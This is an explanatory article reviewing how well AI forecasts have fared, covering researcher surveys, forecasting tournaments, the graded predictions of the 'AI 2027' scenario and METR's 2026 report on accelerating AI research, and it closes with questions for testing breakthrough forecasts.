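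Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts and laypeople gave similar dates in their AI forecasts, came from a spreadsheet error. Katja Grace of AI Impacts noticed that the public data had no column separating experts from anyone else. Armstrong and Sotala had apparently misread a column that recorded how each person had arrived at a prediction, and they agreed with her correction. AI Impacts later found that people working specifically on artificial general intelligence (AGI) gave earlier dates than other AI researchers. They might know more about the subject, but people who think AGI is close are also more likely to choose to work on it.

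The clustering around twenty years doesn't depend on that error. A date twenty years away is close enough to interest people and far enough off that nobody will check it soon. If forecasters in every decade say "twenty years", their answers contain almost no information about when AI will arrive.

### Surveys of AI researchers

*Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by around 2040 to 2050. AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. The questions have barely changed across these four surveys, according to its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), which makes the answers easier to compare.

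Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) summarises the latest survey, which AI Impacts ran in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The table combines its figures with those from the earlier surveys. The last two columns give the year by which researchers, taken together, saw a 50% chance of the event.

| Survey | Responses analysed | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Machines can take over every occupation |
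|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 |

The expected wait for machines that do every task fell from 45 years to 18 in the eight years between the first survey and the last. These researchers have therefore changed their answer rather than just repeating "twenty years", although their newest answer falls in the range Armstrong and Sotala found so popular. It also matches the earliest dates in Müller and Bostrom's survey, which was done when deep learning had barely begun to spread. The two surveys had different respondents and slightly different questions, which may affect the answer as much as a decade of evidence does.

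Wording has an even larger effect. In 2024, the forecast dates for machines being able to do every task and every occupation were 56 years apart. The dates should be close together, because an occupation is a bundle of tasks, and machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can take over every occupation. Adoption doesn't explain the gap, because the question about occupations asks only what machines could do. Portfolio says that AI Impacts has no clear explanation. People may picture abstract exercises when they hear "task" and a real surgeon when they hear "occupation".

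Even the dates in the table depend on choices made after the survey. Adamczewski (2024) explains in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. The analysts fit a curve through each set of three and then combine the curves. Someone who answers 10% by 2034, 20% by 2044 and 35% by 2064 never names a year with a 50% chance, so that year, the median, has to come from the fitted curve. Different curves can match all three answers but give medians decades apart.

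The sample is another weakness. For the 2024 survey, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses and got replies from about 10%. Researchers at the leading companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences AI Impacts drew its list from.

Nobody can yet check forecasts of when human-level AI will arrive, but some narrower forecasts can be checked. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python in about eight years, and it could do so in about five. They expected robots to fold laundry as fast as a shop assistant by about 2022, but no robot could do so by then. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that researchers surveyed in 2023 saw at least an even chance that by 2028 AI could download a language model and adapt it to a new task without help. By July 2026, AI agents were doing all the engineering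 for whole research papers, so that forecast was either about right or slightly too late.

The largest known miss was in mathematics. In December 2024, the median respondent expected AI to solve a major open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054 (Todd, 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). In September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the seven, the Navier–Stokes problem. Mathematicians may need years to confirm the proof. But AI had solved hundreds of other open problems by October, so the 2054 date looks far too late even if the proof fails.

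### Tournaments and panels

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, held a tournament between June and October 2022. It brought together 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events. They exchanged arguments and could revise their answers. Three years later the institute checked the probabilities they had given to what then happened:

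| What happened by mid-2025 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| The best score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The best score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| The best score on QuALITY, a test of reading long passages | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

One common way to score a probability is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower is better. On the Olympiad question:

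- Superforecasters: (1 − 0.023)² ≈ 0.95
- Experts: (1 − 0.086)² ≈ 0.84
- Anyone who said 50%: (1 − 0.5)² = 0.25

Both groups did much worse than chance on these four questions. But the questions were related, and a single burst of progress in language models affected them all, so the misses are closer to one large error than to four separate ones. Over all the tournament questions that had come due, including those on other subjects, the two groups were about equally accurate.

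In 2025 the institute started a standing panel that asks experts, superforecasters and members of the public about AI at regular intervals. Todd, who is a member, compared its forecasts and his own with events up to October 2026:

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
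| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, competition programming | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time, as METR measures it | Most: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

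Todd's own forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical error was larger than the table suggests. He found that superforecasters and the public expected the least progress and AI experts somewhat more. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to expect too much, but they were only slightly too optimistic. Advances they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to eighteen months.

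The panel forecast AI's effect on the wider economy more accurately. Most members expected no large effect on employment or national income by now, and there hasn't been one.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also assumed that equal percentage-point gains were equally hard, but on many benchmarks, going from 2% to 4% takes about as much progress as going from 10% to 20%. If a score rises from 2% to 4% in six months, a forecast of 6% after another six months may therefore be far too low.

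In 2020, Metaculus forecasters thought the first general AI system was roughly 50 years away, but by early 2025 their median was about 2031. New information should change a forecast, but not repeatedly in the same direction. If forecasters can tell that next year's news will probably bring their date forward, they should bring it forward now.

### How accurate was "AI 2027"?

In April 2025 a small research group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI takes over AI research during 2027 and soon far exceeds human abilities. It contained dozens of checkable predictions, which is unusual for such a scenario.

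In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the actual pace of AI progress with the pace predicted in their own scenario. If a benchmark took ten months to reach a level the scenario had predicted after six and a half, they scored its pace as 65%. Across all the measurable predictions, they estimated that progress was at about 65% of the predicted pace, and they judged most of the other predictions to be on schedule. In July 2026 they raised the overall estimate to about 75%.

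The grade depends on the averaging method. In the original scoring, Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged within categories first so that a category with many predictions wouldn't dominate. Weighting each prediction equally instead gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

Progress at 65% of the story's pace would delay its events only modestly. The events it sets in January 2027, 21 months after publication, would take 21/0.65, or about 32 months, and so happen in December 2027. Those it sets at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. Revenue has been higher than in the story, which had the largest AI company earning at a rate of $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's rate was about $65 billion.

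*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* reaches a much less favourable verdict after comparing *AI 2027* with records of how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. Real work is messier than benchmark tasks, and between June and October 2026 the length of real tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or METR's trend implied. These records are closer to what people care about than test scores are. But they cover only a few months and include little from Anthropic, which hasn't published equally detailed data even though the evidence of acceleration is strongest there.

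Both verdicts could be correct. AI may improve on schedule at tasks with clear answers while remaining much less useful in ordinary research.

### METR's surprise of November 2026

In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Few forecasters had expected this. That spring, Todd had estimated that AI was making overall progress about 1.2 times as fast, using Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that it made researchers 1.6 times as productive. METR itself wrote that a marked acceleration would be surprising, because ideas get harder to find and progress depends on growing compute (a German version of the text appears in uncutnews' *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*).

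In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) took METR's figures to mean that AI was making progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, they had published forecasts from their mathematical model. Even under its most aggressive assumptions, the model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November.

An event with a 4% chance should happen about one time in 25, so this miss alone wouldn't discredit the model. The acceleration is also an estimate, and other analyses of the same benchmarks put it as low as 1.1 times. If the low figures are right, the earlier forecasts were fine.

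Lifland and colleagues now all think it likely that a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. Previously, even the most bullish of them had put the chance of one arriving before 2029 at 50%. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, wrote that METR's report pointed to much shorter timelines than most outside researchers had projected. The report surprised the *AI 2027* team, among others.

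*Quickly, There's No Time* agrees with the direction of these changes but warns that some people are overreacting. It puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and argues that anyone who believed what Anthropic and OpenAI were saying about themselves would have changed their views months earlier.

### Trends, milestones and methods

Forecasts that extend a measured trend have the best record. The Toronto team expected bigger networks and datasets to keep improving image recognition, and they did. Moore's law held for more than four decades. Such forecasts usually fail because the slope changes, as it did for AI in 2024. Suppose a model can complete five-hour tasks half the time. The table extends that for a year at the two rates METR published in January 2026:

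| Doubling time | Growth in a year | Task length after a year |
|---|---|---|
| 196 days, the average since 2019 | 3.6 times | 18 hours |
| 89 days, the average since 2024 | 17 times | 86 hours |

Cotra (2026) recounts in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that she had to choose between these trends in January 2026. She predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with a middle range of about 15 to 40. Within weeks METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours, and by early March she thought her forecast was much too low. According to *METR Time Horizons*, METR's original report had already mentioned a possible speedup in 2024, but only six data points supported it.

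Forecasters can also expect progress to speed up too soon. Ryan Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, recalls thinking that AI might reach eight-hour tasks by August 2025 if companies greatly expanded reinforcement learning. They did, but GPT-5, released that month, managed only a little over two hours. Progress in 2025 had been about 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps. Both forecasters knew the data well, but they erred in opposite directions within a year.

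Dates for broad milestones have a much worse record. Simon's and Minsky's predictions failed outright, and the date for machines taking over every occupation moved by 48 years between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. A forecaster has to guess the trend, the level of capability the milestone needs, and the other obstacles, and can be wrong about all of them. Bengio and colleagues give no single date and consider a plateau, steady progress and dramatic acceleration all plausible before 2030.

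Predictions of new methods are so rare that nobody has a useful record of them. Japan's planners backed logic programming in 1982 and DARPA backed expert systems a year later, and both were wrong. Hinton was right about neural networks decades before they succeeded. Yann LeCun made a good forecast in 2016, when he compared intelligence to a cake made mostly of learning without labelled examples, with reinforcement learning as the cherry on top. Language models do learn mostly by predicting unlabelled text. But LeCun expected the big gains to come from video, and has since argued that language models are the wrong path.

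Researchers can still have a view on whether AGI needs a new method. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that in an October 2026 poll of 103 AI researchers by the news site Cybernews, 52% thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19% thought current methods were enough, and 26% thought they might be. Anyone in the majority who also gives a date for AGI is predicting when that breakthrough will happen. Popper's objection applies to that part of the forecast, even if the date comes from a trend line.

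### Who benefits, and who remembers?

AI companies need investors, customers and staff, who are all easier to attract if great advances are near. In March 2025 Anthropic's Dario Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That didn't happen, at least across the industry. Anthropic reported a share above 80% for its own code in May 2026, and Google reported about 50% for its own the same year.

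A company can also have reasons to understate its progress. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report. The public version said AI was speeding up research "but not yet by a factor of 2", a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. The private version gave a central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

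Sceptics have interests too. LeCun's start-up raised $1.03 billion on the premise that mainstream language models lack something essential. Writers known for doubting AI, or for warning about it, risk their reputations by changing their minds. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted that AI would soon make great progress in mathematics. The critic Gary Marcus called the prediction "pure fantasy", according to Todd.

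Still, a forecaster's track record is a better guide to accuracy than their motives. In Todd's comparison, superforecasters did worst even though they have little to gain from AI succeeding or failing, while company leaders, who have a great deal to gain, came fairly close.

People also remember bold forecasts that come true, such as Schmidt's, and forget the rest. Suppose 1,000 commentators each make ten bold predictions, and every prediction has a 2% chance of coming true. About 16 commentators will be right at least twice by luck alone, and they will look like skilled forecasters. Only a full list of someone's predictions can show whether their successes were luck.

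Even a complete list of predictions can give a misleading success rate if the forecaster grades it. In 2010 the inventor Ray Kurzweil reviewed 147 predictions he had made for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. When Armstrong had volunteers assess a similar set from Kurzweil's 1999 book, they rated a little over 40% true or mostly true. Much of the difference came from vague wording, which Kurzweil could interpret generously.

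Some forecasting questions can't be graded fairly. Metaculus's question about "weakly general" AI requires a system to pass a test of the kind used for the Loebner Prize, a contest for humanlike conversation last held in 2019. Cotra's forecast of 24 hours may never get a reliable score, because METR doesn't trust its measurements above 16 hours. In the Cybernews poll, 22% of researchers said that AGI already exists and 4% said it never will, even though they were all given the same definition, so better definitions alone won't settle such disagreements.

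### Tests for a forecast of a breakthrough

Anyone can ask the following questions about a forecast. The example for each is Lifland and colleagues' prediction that a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027.

1. **What would settle it?** They define the milestone roughly as the point where a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have the world's best human researchers without AI. No company is likely to make that choice openly, so people may argue for years about whether it has happened.
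2. **Does it depend on a condition?** The forecast assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If laboratories do slow down, its failure to come true will tell us little.
3. **Is it a trend, a milestone or a new method?** This one extends several trends to reach a milestone, so it needs the trends to continue and the milestone to be in the right place on them.
4. **What does a simpler method give?** Extending different measures gives dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, and their full model gives February 2027 when they fit it to METR's estimate. Most of these calculations rely on data from Anthropic, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.
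5. **How did the same people's earlier forecasts do?** *AI 2027* ran somewhat too fast, and their model of August 2026 was apparently too slow. They publish their errors, which few forecasters do, but they also grade themselves.
6. **What do they gain if people believe it?** They want an industry-wide pause, and a near date makes that more urgent. They may also want a pause because they believe the date.
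7. **How much has the forecast moved?** In December 2025 the group's new model put the full automation of coding about three years later than its previous one had. Eleven months later, one report persuaded the group to bring its dates forward sharply. A forecast that can move by years within a single year needs a range at least that wide.
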